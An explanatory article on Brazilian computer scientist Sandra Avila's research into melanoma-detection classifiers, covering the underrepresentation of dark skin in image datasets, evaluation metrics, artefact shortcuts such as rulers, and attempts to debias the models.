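# Sandra Avila on fairness, representation and dataset bias in medical AI

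## Who is Sandra Avila, and how do the skin-cancer classifiers she studies work?

Sandra Avila is a Brazilian computer scientist at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), in the state of São Paulo. She builds and tests machine-learning models that classify images of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. Melanoma is the most dangerous common form of skin cancer, but doctors can usually cure it if they find it early. Avila also criticizes her own field, arguing that its image collections show mostly white skin and that a model can score well on tests and still have serious faults. She opposes using a model on patients until its makers have shown that it works for those patients.

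Avila's university page lists a first degree from the Federal University of Sergipe (2006), a master's from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (2008) and a joint doctorate from Minas Gerais and the Sorbonne (2013). She came to Unicamp as a postdoctoral researcher in 2013, became an assistant professor in 2017 and has been an associate professor since 2025. She belongs to Recod.ai, an artificial intelligence laboratory whose name comes from "reasoning for complex data". She studies skin lesions, among other subjects, and her students also work on language models and on software that detects images of child sexual abuse.

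The melanoma project began in 2014 as a partnership with Eduardo Valle of Unicamp's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. Avila told the university's newspaper, in an interview quoted by F3 Notícias in about 2019, that she wanted to put the system "inside a health post, for example, where there is no dermatologist" (a health post is a small public clinic for primary care). The team imagined a mobile phone with a magnifying lens attached, which would give a quick result and leave the final decision to a doctor. Avila wanted to catch melanoma earlier because people often notice a lesion only when it grows, itches or bleeds, and by then, according to her figures, the chance of a cure has dropped from 97% to 14%.

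The same report gave the system an accuracy of 86%. Alceu Bissoto, then Avila's doctoral student, cautioned that the figure came from a public set of images whose diagnoses the team already knew, and did not necessarily reflect a real situation. The Portuguese word for "accuracy" in the report was *precisão*, which in a newspaper can mean almost any measure of correctness. Here it probably meant AUC, a ranking measure explained below.

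Later accounts gave higher figures. In 2021 *Digital diagnosis*, an article in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of the São Paulo research funder FAPESP, reported a success rate above 90% on images taken through a dermatoscope, a device that lights and magnifies the skin, but only 70% on phone photographs. This gap was a problem for the original plan, because the places that most needed the tool would have had to use it with phone photographs. Avila told the magazine that many health centres and "even entire towns in the countryside" lack dermatoscopes as well as dermatologists. *The Day I Discovered I Was Collaborating on a Eugenics Project*, an essay Avila co-wrote, later put the accuracy above 95%. It also corrected years of press reports about "software", explaining that the group had models but nothing a clinic could install. None of these accounts gives the share of melanomas among the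 test images, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

### Statements, awards and projects

- 2017: Avila's team comes third in the lesion-classification part of an international melanoma-detection challenge, according to Unicamp's *Awards & Achievements*.
- 2018 to 2021: Google gives the group's skin-lesion projects a Latin America Research Award each year. Pesquisa FAPESP counts earlier awards to the same research from 2016.
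- 2019: "(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets", with Bissoto, wins the best-paper prize at a workshop on skin image analysis. A sequel on attempts to remove bias, "Debiasing skin lesion datasets and models? Not so fast", earns an honourable mention in 2020.
- 2021: Avila tells Pesquisa FAPESP, "We need a database that reflects Brazilian diversity." In the same year she describes several kinds of bias to Krishma Carreira, in *Quais os limites éticos da inteligência artificial e como evitar vieses discriminatórios* ("What are the ethical limits of artificial intelligence and how to avoid discriminatory biases").
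- 2022: Google gives her an Award for Inclusion Research for "Dark Skin Matters: Fair and Unbiased Skin Lesion Models".
- 2023: On an anthropology podcast, Mundaréu's *Todo laboratório é sobre pessoas* (2023) ("Every laboratory is about people"), she says that her field should talk less about technique and more about ethics, a line she had already used with Carreira. The essay on the "eugenics project", written with the anthropologist Marisol Marini, grew out of that recording.
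- 2025: L'Oréal's Brazilian group gives its inclusive dermatology award to "Peles Negras Importam" ("Black Skin Matters"), a project on AI models for lesions on black skin.
- April 2026: On a Unicamp podcast about food, Prato de Ciência's *IA no prato* (2026) ("AI on the plate"), she says that a skin-cancer model built without Black people should not be expected to work for them.

Avila's students are continuing this work. She lists a master's project by Eduarda Gavião on classifying lesions on black skin, and another by Bruna Osti that applies causal methods to skin-lesion classification.

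### The images

These models use two kinds of image. Dermoscopic images are magnified pictures taken through a dermatoscope, which shows pigment patterns that the naked eye misses. Clinical images are ordinary photographs taken with a camera or phone. The same mole can look quite different in the two, which helps explain the drop from above 90% to 70%.

Most research models, including Avila's, learn from the ISIC Archive, the large public collection of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Nearly all of its images are dermoscopic. Avila's group worked with 23,906 public images at the time of the 86% result and with more than 50,000 by 2021. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which began as teaching material for doctors, is much smaller, with about a thousand cases. It pairs dermoscopic and clinical images of the same lesion and adds experts' notes on the structures visible in it.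 Because its images come from a different source, researchers can run a cross-dataset test by training a model on the ISIC Archive and testing it on the Atlas.

Researchers usually describe the skin tones in an image collection using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from 1 (very pale, always burns) to 6 (very dark, never burns). Dermatologists devised it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it records colour only coarsely. Google adopted a ten-tone alternative, the Monk scale, to check its own products, as Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022) reported. Most of the skin-lesion literature still uses Fitzpatrick types.

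### From labelled images to a diagnosis

Doctors who look for melanoma by eye follow the "ABCDE" rule, which The Rio Times spelled out in its report on the Unicamp project: asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours, a diameter above six millimetres, and evolution over time. Nobody writes that rule into a modern classifier. The developers supply examples, and training finds whatever patterns separate them. (The last letter is out of reach in any case, since a single image cannot show change.)

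The examples are images labeled with a diagnosis, which for melanomas a biopsy has normally confirmed. Developers split the images into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to guide choices such as when to stop training, and a test set that they hold back for the final score. Avila said on Prato de Ciência that her group had to explain this protocol to nutrition researchers before they could work together.

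A deep network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a few thousand melanoma images are too few to set them well. Developers therefore usually pre-train the network on a bigger task first, typically using more than a million labelled photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. The network learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, which also helps it analyse skin images. A newer method, self-supervised pre-training, needs no labels. The network might, for example, learn by filling in hidden parts of its input. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023) describes this method in its glossary, and Avila's student Levy Chaves won an honourable mention in 2022 for a paper evaluating it on skin lesions.

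Next comes fine-tuning. The developers replace the network's last layer with one that gives a single score, *z*, and convert it into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

This *p* is the model's probability of melanoma. For each training image, a loss function measures how wrong *p* was. The usual loss is −ln(*p*) when the lesion is a melanoma and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is benign. A melanoma with *p* = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one with *p* = 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. After each small batch of images, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

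The finished model outputs a probability. To turn that into a clinical decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which a lesion counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but sends more healthy people for a biopsy. Training does not determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless referral.

### What the scores measure

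If 10 of 100 lesions are melanomas, a model that calls every lesion benign has an accuracy of 90%, but its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, is 0%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of the share of melanomas it classifies correctly (0%) and the share of benign lesions it classifies correctly (100%).

The table sets that useless model beside an invented but more realistic classifier at two thresholds.

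| Model | Melanomas caught (of 10) | Benign lesions flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | none to measure | 50% |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 8 | 18 | 80% | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| Classifier, lower threshold | 9 | 36 | 63% | 90% | 20% | 75% |

Precision is the share of the model's melanoma predictions that are correct. The useless model has the highest accuracy. The lower threshold has the worst accuracy of the three, but a health post might still prefer it because it misses only one cancer in ten.

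AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion. With 10 melanomas and 90 benign lesions, there are 900 possible pairs, and if the melanoma scores higher in 774 of them, the AUC is 86%. A model that gives every lesion the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. If the 86% figure from 2019 was an AUC, it measured how well the model ranked lesions, not the percentage of patients who would get the right answer.

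All of these measures describe only how the model performs on the test images. If none of the 100 lesions is on dark skin, the model's sensitivity for dark skin is zero divided by zero, and no other measure can show how well the model performs on dark skin.

### Kinds of bias

In the 2021 interview with Carreira, Avila distinguished several sources of bias, the first of which was historical. Brazil's prisons hold more Black people than white people, she said, so an algorithm trained on that population to pick out suspects would tend to pick Black people. She said "the algorithm learned wrong, because we taught it wrong." The data in this case may be an accurate record of an unjust world.

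She then named spurious correlations, links that hold in the dataset but not in real patients. In her example, from the Covid-19 pandemic, some models that read chest X-rays based their answers on artefacts in the image instead of on the lungs.

Avila also mentioned bias from the technique and bias in interpretation, without giving examples. Bias from the technique can come from the loss function. If 20 of 1,000 training images show dark skin, they contribute about 2% of the average that training tries to lower, so a model can reach a low average while failing on most of them. Avila made a related point on Mundaréu two years later, when she said that developers should sometimes unbalance the training on purpose, because they cannot treat every case as a simple one. An example of bias in interpretation would be assuming that the 86% would hold for patients in a clinic.

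The lack of dark skin in the images came up elsewhere in the interview, and Avila did not assign it to any of these headings. It fits none of them neatly, because an archive with hardly any dark skin is an incomplete record of who gets skin cancer, whereas the prison data may be a faithful record of an unjust world. "Dataset bias", in the broad sense of any difference between a collection and the world where the model will be used, covers both this problem and spurious correlations.

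The two faults that matter most for skin cancer, people missing from the data and misleading cues in the images, need different remedies. When people are missing, the model has little chance to learn what their lesions look like, and the remedy begins with finding those patients and photographing them. Misleading cues can cause errors even when the data includes everyone. If doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, rulers will appear more often next to melanomas, and a model can raise its score by detecting rulers. More photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen that link.

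An ordinary test can miss both faults because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they have the same gaps and include the same rulers. A cross-dataset test is more likely to reveal that a classifier relies on rulers, since another hospital may use them differently or not at all. It will reveal a failure on dark skin only if the second collection has enough images of dark skin.

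## Why does dark skin go missing from the image collections, and does that harm diagnosis?

Images of melanoma on dark skin are scarce because people with dark skin get the disease less often, doctors often overlook it when they do, and much of the data comes from countries with mostly white populations. Avila has described most of these causes, as well as her own project's decision to leave out hands and feet. It is harder to show that this scarcity makes classifiers worse, because it also leaves researchers with very few dark-skin melanomas to test on.

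### How the gap arises

Avila told Carreira in 2021 that the images available for skin-cancer research are "essentially of white people". She said a model built on them would probably give wrong answers in Brazil, because the lesions there look different. In a note to their essay, Avila and Marini write that the group had no choice but to use such images, because the only public data came from white people.

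HAM10000, a popular training set, contains 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) put its ratio of lighter to darker skin at about 20 to 1.

Doctors also miss cases on dark skin, and a melanoma that nobody diagnoses cannot enter an archive as one. Barros and Avila (2022), in *Análise de Modelos Baseados em Redes Neurais Profundas para Lesões de Pele Negra* ("Analysis of models based on deep neural networks for lesions on black skin"), write that most textbooks show no skin disease on Black people, or give it at most 10% of the pictures, a figure they took from a 2020 New York Times article. A dermatologist who has learned only from white skin may fail to recognise the same disease on dark skin, and some doctors and patients believe that dark pigment protects completely. Acral melanoma, the rare form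 on the palms, soles and nails, is especially easy to miss. Those areas get little sun, dermatologists often skip the feet in examinations, and patients mistake the lesion for a fungal infection or an injury.

Few collections record skin type. Barros and Avila cite a review by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues, which found that only 10% of 70 studies gave any information about skin tone for at least one of their datasets. HAM10000 has no skin type labels, and researchers cannot reliably add them afterwards. Morales-Forero and colleagues point out that a close-up of a palm or sole shows light skin even when the patient's skin is mostly dark.

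Melanoma is so rare on dark skin that an archive matching the patient population would hold few examples even if doctors diagnosed every case. Morales-Forero and colleagues give a melanoma incidence of 22 per 100,000 among lighter-skinned people and 0.9 among darker-skinned people, so HAM10000's ratio of 20 to 1 is close to the ratio of these rates. Barros and Avila count 54% of Brazilians as Black. If the same incidence rates applied in Brazil, this group would have only about 5% of the country's melanomas. The true share is probably higher, because the Brazilian category includes many people of mixed ancestry. To include more melanomas on dark skin, an archive's makers would have to seek out extra cases. Rarity does little to justify leaving out benign lesions, which are much easier to find on dark skin.

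### The advice to leave out hands and feet

Several dermatologists helped Avila's group find image collections and interpret the models' mistakes. One advised her to exclude images of fingernails, palms and feet because they were "confusing samples". Avila later realised that these were the places where acral melanoma grows, a form that makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin. She and Marini tell this story in "The Day I Discovered I Was Collaborating on a Eugenics Project", where they write that Avila cried with anger because she felt cheated.

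The Mundaréu podcast, recorded at Unicamp in April 2023, gives a slightly different account. Daniela Manica, one of the hosts, tells the part about hands, nails and feet, and says only that somebody suggested the exclusion. Avila then says that she wants to "make technology to help people" but was working against them, and that she cried a lot that day. Afterwards she decided that the problem first had to be shown "in numbers" so that people would pay attention. The essay attributes its title to something Avila said during the recording, but the published transcript contains neither the phrase nor any mention of the dermatologist. Neither account names the doctor, dates the advice or mentions anyone who pointed out the mistake to her.

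Avila and Marini do not accuse the dermatologist of racism. They write "We don't know" about whether the doctor meant to harm Black people. They argue that computer scientists depend on dermatologists, because they cannot easily check a dermatologist's advice and have to take it on trust. Avila was also a young Black woman dealing with a profession that has great authority in Brazil. They ask whether excluding Black people from a cancer classifier has something in common with eugenics, but decline to answer. Eugenics normally means a deliberate attempt to control who is born, so their title goes further than their argument.

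The advice had some technical basis. Melanomas on palms and soles are rare and look different from those elsewhere, so a model trained on few examples will often get them wrong. But if developers remove such images from the test set as well, the score rises while the model remains just as bad at diagnosing these melanomas. At least some of the group's later models did learn from images of palms and soles. When Barros assembled a test set from the ISIC Archive, 400 such images met the criteria, but 251 had to be removed because the models had already trained on them.

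In the essay, Avila and Marini make too strong a claim when they write that the exclusion of black skin from diagnostic tools "resulted in a higher mortality rate". Their own notes give a better explanation, late diagnosis by doctors, which they say is older than any algorithm. Avila's models could not have contributed, because no clinic was using them.

### A test on palms, soles and nails

Barros's 2022 report, her final undergraduate project, became *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks-Based Models for Black Skin Lesions* (Barros, Chaves and Avila, 2023), the group's main attempt to measure the problem. The team tested six existing models, all built on the ResNet-50 network design and fine-tuned on a 2019 set of ISIC images. Five had self-supervised pre-training, and the sixth was pre-trained on labelled data, the usual method. For each test image, the program made 50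 altered copies (flipped, rotated or recoloured, for example) and averaged the model's probabilities across them. An average of 0.5 or more counted as melanoma.

Because few collections record skin type, the first analysis used body site as a stand-in. The team found 126 images of melanomas and 302 of benign lesions on hands, feet and nails. The six models averaged 78.5% balanced accuracy, 73.1% precision and 67.3% sensitivity, so they missed about one melanoma in three. Barros and colleagues contrast this with results "above 90%" on ISIC 2019 but don't name the measure. If it was AUC, those results are not comparable with balanced accuracy.

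Much of the drop came from the source of the images. On the 149 acral images from the ISIC Archive, the models had a mean balanced accuracy of 87.6% and a sensitivity of 81.3%, according to Barros and Avila's earlier report. This implies they detected only about 26 of the 54 melanomas from other sources, or 49%. Of those 54, 46 came from online atlases, which have no common standard for taking pictures. The other eight were too few to support much of a conclusion. Two came from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of phone photographs, and six came from three lesions in a dermoscopy atlas, which the team counted twice because each had both a dermoscopic and a clinical image.

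This analysis contains little evidence about skin colour. The ISIC Archive supplied 72 of the 126 melanomas, and Barros and colleagues describe the ISIC data as "presenting only white skin images". None of the 98 PAD-UFES-20 photographs of hands and feet is labelled as skin type 5 or 6, and 54 have no skin-type label. The results do suggest that images of palms and soles are somewhat harder for these models, and that images from unfamiliar sources are much harder.

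The abstract also misleadingly says that melanoma "is more common in black people". This could be true only in the sense that the acral form makes up a larger share of melanoma cases in black people. The paper's introduction says people of colour have a lower overall risk of melanoma, and the 2022 report says the disease is about 20 times more common in white people.

### Results by skin type

The second analysis used three collections that do record Fitzpatrick type. Dermatologists assigned the skin types in Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), whose makers deliberately included a wide range of skin tones. Fitzpatrick 17k comes from two online atlases. The third was PAD-UFES-20 again, this time with lesions from the whole body. The figures below are averages over the six models.

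| Collection | Skin types | Melanomas | Benign lesions | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | 1–2 | 7 | 153 | 58.3% | 21.5% |
| DDI | 3–4 | 7 | 153 | 46.1% | 0% |
| DDI | 5–6 | 7 | 134 | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 1–2 | 331 | 1,115 | 61.0% | 31.6% |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 3–4 | 168 | 842 | 58.8% | 30.2% |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 5–6 | 47 | 203 | 59.0% | 45.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 1–2 | 38 | 246 | 58.2% | 31.1% |
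| PAD-UFES-20 | 3–4 | 14 | 153 | 55.2% | 19.0% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 5–6 | 0 | 6 | not meaningful | none to measure |

The DDI rows contain too few melanomas to compare. With only seven, finding or missing one more changes a model's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The paper's table of individual models also has a copying error in the DDI results. Five of the six rows for types 5–6 repeat figures from Fitzpatrick 17k, including sensitivities that are impossible with seven melanomas. PAD-UFES-20 has no melanomas on the darkest skin.

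On Fitzpatrick 17k, the remaining dataset, the models detected a larger share of melanomas on the darkest skin than on the lightest. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of benign lesions there, about 28% on types 5–6 against 10% on types 1–2, judging by the published averages. The models seem to have been more likely to classify a lesion on dark skin as melanoma, whether or not it was. Perhaps a network trained on pale skin treats darker colour itself as a sign of melanoma, but Barros and colleagues did not test that.

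The models also did badly on white skin, missing more than two-thirds of the melanomas on skin types 1–2 in every collection. They were trained on dermoscopic images, but these three collections contain clinical ones. The change in image type probably lowered performance more than skin colour did, and it could easily hide a smaller effect of colour. Barros and colleagues conclude that the models "only perform well on lesions in white skin on common regions affected". Their figures justify keeping these models out of clinics, but they do not show good performance on white skin in general.

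### Why precision fell by half in Colombia

Morales-Forero and colleagues used dermoscopic images for both training and testing. They trained five standard networks on HAM10000 and tested them on the BOSQUE set, 165 images from Bogotá. It has 107 lesions on skin types 1–3 and 58 on types 4–6. They counted melanoma, other skin cancers and actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) as malignant.

The largest gap was in precision, the share of a model's alarms that were correct. For ResNet50, the best of the five models, it was 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin. The counts behind the published rates suggest an explanation other than the model recognising lesions less well on darker skin.

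| ResNet50 on the BOSQUE set | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant lesions detected | 70 (88.6%) | 15 (78.9%) |
| Benign lesions | 28 | 39 |
| False alarms | 8 (28.6%) | 16 (41.0%) |
| Precision | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |

About 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, against 33% on darker skin. Precision depends on this share as well as on the model. If *s* is sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the malignant share, then:

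precision = *s* × *m* / (*s* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

With the darker group's error rates (*s* = 0.789, *f* = 0.410) and the lighter group's malignant share (*m* = 0.738), precision would be 84%. With the lighter group's error rates and the darker group's malignant share, it would be 60%. So the model's higher error rates on darker skin explain 5 to 12 points of the 41-point gap, depending on the order of the calculation, and the mix of patients explains the rest.

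This is clearer with DenseNet121, another of the five networks. It correctly cleared 39.3% of benign lesions on lighter skin and 38.5% on darker skin, with sensitivities of 94.9% and 89.5% respectively. Its precision still fell from 0.815 on lighter skin to 0.415 on darker skin.

Missed cancers lower a model's sensitivity, while false alarms lower its precision. In their introduction, Morales-Forero and colleagues instead take low precision to mean that a model is more likely to call a cancer benign. ResNet50 missed 4 of 19 malignant lesions on darker skin and 9 of 79 on lighter skin, a difference that could well be chance. The published p-value of 0.095 was calculated from all 58 lesions on darker skin and all 107 on lighter skin, although only the malignant ones count towards sensitivity. With the right numbers it is about 0.27, and the same correction gives about 0.29 for the gap in false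 alarms. A study would need roughly 200 malignant lesions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point drop in sensitivity. BOSQUE has 19 on darker skin, and even Fitzpatrick 17k has only 47 melanomas on types 5 and 6.

The paper mainly proposes judging a dataset by its results for each group of patients instead of by its composition. In its practical form, "predictive representativity" is a model's score for the group minus its score for everyone, and experts decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. For ResNet50's precision on darker skin, this gives 0.484 − 0.780 = −0.296. The proposal makes sense for sensitivity and false-alarm rates, but with precision, a model that made errors at the same rates in every group would still fail wherever cancer was less common.

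### Newer models

Recent tests of larger models, which take images and answer in text, also find gaps between skin tones. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), dermatologists assessed one such model, SkinGPT-4, on 300 cases of six skin diseases. It did worse on darker skin, with differences of 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest tones. The researchers then fine-tuned their own models, and the best one scored 0.90 for demographic parity on skin types 5 and 6 and 0.83 on types 1 and 2. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a certain answer in each group. It doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a model could score high and still diagnose poorly.

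*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1, a newer model designed to be fair across skin types, reached only 41.4% accuracy on Fitzpatrick 17k for the group it served worst. The paper also reports that the model's lowest accuracy on DDI was five times that of standard multimodal models. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, theirs must have been 20% or less. These results cover many skin diseases, and melanomas are a small part of both collections, so these scores could improve while a model still missed the cancers that concern Avila.

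Images of dark skin are still scarce. In August 2026, *MIFR*, which presents a method meant to work equally well across skin tones and image types, described most public dermatology datasets as "dominated by lighter skin tones".

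## Can a classifier score well for the wrong reasons, and can that be corrected?

Avila described to Carreira how Covid-19 X-ray models relied on artefacts instead of the lungs, and her group has found similar shortcuts in skin-lesion collections. The group has also made models rely less on artefacts it had labelled, but the benefit on images from other sources has been uneven.

### Hiding the lesion

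Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how well a network could classify lesions that it could not see. They took 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive and 872 dermoscopic images from the Atlas, and made three altered versions of each collection:

1. They painted the inside of each lesion black. This removed its colours and pigment patterns but left its outline.
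2. They covered the whole lesion with a black rectangle, which hid the border. The size of the rectangle still showed roughly how big the lesion was.
3. They enlarged the smaller rectangles to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the image, to hide the size as well.

They fine-tuned the same pre-trained network separately for each version and tested it on images altered the same way. In the ISIC test, they trained the network on 70% of the images and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this for ten different splits. For the cross-dataset test, they trained it on all the ISIC images.

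| What the network saw | AUC, ISIC | AUC, trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Inside of the lesion hidden | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Border hidden too | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Size hidden too | 71.1% | 71.5% |

With completely blank images the AUC was 50%, the same as guessing, so the scores in the table must have come from something in the pictures. Bissoto and colleagues blame artefacts and other dataset bias. That is probably partly right, but the third version still contained some legitimate clues. Lesions too big for the 250-pixel square kept their larger rectangles, and melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions. The skin around a lesion can also help with diagnosis.

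Retraining the network each time also limits the conclusion, because it shows only that the images contain usable cues outside the lesion. A network that sees the whole lesion might use those cues less.

The team also tried giving the network more medical information. Experts had mapped five structures that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules, on the ISIC images. Adding these maps to the full images did not improve the score. Networks given only the maps, or only the pixels inside the mapped structures, scored lower than those given only the surrounding skin. The maps showed where a structure was but not whether it looked regular or irregular, so they left out much of what a dermatologist would use.

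According to the 2019 abstract, the network with hidden lesions beat a benchmark based on dermatologists, whose AUC was 67%. This does not show that the network was better than doctors, because the 67% comes from a questionnaire in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 different ISIC images, 20 of them melanomas. The choice of images matters a great deal. On the Atlas, experts' scores on a standard seven-point checklist gave an AUC of 91.7%, well above the network's 83.5% with the whole lesion visible. But the 91.7% overstates experts' usual performance, since the Atlas is a teaching collection and many of its cases are probably textbook examples.

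### The same test on chest X-rays

Serrano and Avila (2021), in *Análise de Vieses em Modelos de Redes Neurais Profundas* ("Analysis of biases in deep neural network models"), repeated the experiment on 26,684 chest X-rays from a 2018 pneumonia competition. The X-rays predate Covid-19, so the study looked for the same fault but did not test the Covid-19 models.

Serrano and Avila hid the signs of pneumonia by placing black rectangles over the boxes radiologists had drawn around them. Healthy lungs had no boxes, so the researchers had to make up rectangles for those images. In their first attempt, the AUC rose from 88.4% on the original images to 98.7% with the pneumonia hidden, because the made-up rectangles differed from the real ones and the classifier could use that difference to tell which images showed pneumonia.

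They then covered the centre of every image with an identical rectangle. The AUC was 77.4% with 70% of the image hidden and 74.1% with 90% hidden. At 90%, the rectangle hid the lungs in most images. These tests excluded a tenth of the pneumonia images because the smaller rectangle would not have covered their signs of pneumonia. Only bones, wires and black edges remained visible around the margin, and the experiment could not show which of them the network was using.

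### Seven artefacts and a trap

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) looked for the cues in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* by hand-labelling all 3,466 skin images for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. Each correlated at most modestly with malignancy. The networks may have combined several weak cues, but the team thought the main causes were more likely to be differences people cannot easily see, such as those produced by each clinic's equipment.

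They also replaced everything outside the lesion with the same average background and retrained the networks. On ISIC, the AUC fell from 86.3% to 81.5% with the lesion visible, and from 71.1% to 59.8% with the large rectangles in place. The images with rectangles then showed little except the rectangle's size and position, which probably account for most of the 9.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

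The team then built "trap sets", in which the link between a cue and the diagnosis reverses between training and testing. For example, most melanomas with dark corners might go into the training set, and most benign lesions with dark corners into the test set. A model that treats dark corners as a sign of melanoma will then do badly on the test set. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) gives correlations for a later version with more images. The correlation between rulers and melanoma was about 0.15 in a random split (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). In the hardest trap set, it was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing.

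In the 2020 study, an ordinary Inception-v4 network scored 52.6% on the trap test, and a smaller one, ResNet-18, scored 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. But both had also learned something useful about lesions, since they scored 78.5% and 72.2% on the Atlas.

### Training a network to discard a cue

To remove the artefacts' influence, the 2020 team used a method called Learning Not to Learn, which another group had developed. The early layers of a network turn an image into a set of features, and the later layers use those features to make the diagnosis. The team first trained the network in the usual way, then attached seven small classifiers to the features, one for each artefact. Each small classifier learned to detect its artefact, while the early layers received the opposite correction and became worse at representing it:

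*θ* ← *θ* − *η* × (gradient of the diagnosis loss − 0.3 × gradient of the artefact losses)

*θ* stands for the parameters of the early layers and *η* for the step size. The gradient of a loss is how the loss changes as the parameters change, and subtracting it from the parameters lowers the loss. The second minus sign reverses the effect for the artefacts, so training raises their losses while lowering the diagnosis loss.

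| Network and treatment | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopic | AUC, Atlas clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, ordinary | 52.6% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| Inception-v4, average background | 55.8% | 72.4% | not reported |
| ResNet-152, debiased | 54.5% | 78.4% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-18, average background | 62.4% | 70.5% | not reported |
| ResNet-18, debiased | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

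The best clinical result, 70.1%, came from a debiased ResNet-152, but the team did not report an ordinary ResNet-152 for a fair comparison. For ResNet-18, debiasing added 6.7 points on the trap test, 3.8 on the dermoscopic images and 2.4 on the clinical ones. The clinical gain is no bigger than the variation between runs, and the trap score was still close to what guessing would achieve. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that existing methods were "not ready to solve the bias issue".

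A debiased model can score worse on an ordinary test even when the debiasing has worked. Suppose 40% of the melanomas in a collection have a ruler beside them, against 20% of the benign lesions. If we pair melanomas with benign lesions at random, only the melanoma has a ruler in 32% of pairs, and only the benign lesion has one in 12%. The other 56% are ties, which count half. A model that detects only rulers therefore has an AUC of 32 + 28 = 60%. At a hospital that puts a ruler beside every lesion, its AUC would be 50%.

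A model that doesn't use rulers loses this advantage on the first collection. But a lower score could also mean that debiasing damaged the model, so researchers need trap sets or outside collections to find out which explanation is right.

### Better results, within limits

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues did much better on their own trap sets than they had two years earlier. They sorted the training images by diagnosis and exact combination of artefacts, which gave more than 90 groups. They then used GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss instead of lowering the average loss. A model that depends on rulers will do badly on melanomas without them, and GroupDRO gives those errors heavy weight in training even if the group is small.

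On the hardest trap set, this raised the AUC from 58% to 68%. The AUC reached 74% when the team also replaced the background of each test image with random noise and enlarged the lesion, a step they call NoiseCrop. NoiseCrop alone raised an ordinary model's AUC to about 72% without retraining. The ordinary model had evidently learned real signs of melanoma, but the artefacts overrode them in its predictions.

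Results on other collections were mixed. GroupDRO helped on PH2, whose dermoscopic images have dark corners like those in the training data. Adding NoiseCrop helped on the phone photographs of PAD-UFES-20, where ink marks are common, but lowered scores elsewhere. On the Atlas's dermoscopic images, where the rulers look different, the ordinary model still scored best. The models seem to have learned to ignore particular artefacts without relying more on medical signs in general. Avila had expected such limits. When Carreira asked her in 2021 whether companies' techniques for detecting bias worked, she said they did, but always within a limited scope.

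Labelling more artefacts is unlikely to be enough, because nobody can label every weak link between an artefact and a diagnosis in a real collection. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, added coloured squares to images and varied how often the colour matched the diagnosis, from 52% of the time (50% would mean no link) to 80%. Even weak links affected the models' predictions.

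Another method asks a person for help with each image. In *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023), the user marks points on the lesion and points on any artefact. The network's last feature layer consists of many maps, each of which responds to a different pattern, and the program gives each map a score:

score = *α* × (response at the lesion points) − (1 − *α*) × (response at the artefact points)

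The method keeps the top 10% of maps and sets the rest to zero. With *α* at 0.2, which gives the artefacts more weight, 20 points of each kind raised the AUC on the hardest trap set from 58.4% to 75.0%. One point of each kind raised it to 72.2%. Marking a ruler takes no training in dermatology, so a health worker could probably do it. But a few points cannot represent hair or gel bubbles, and the team tested the method only on ISIC images.

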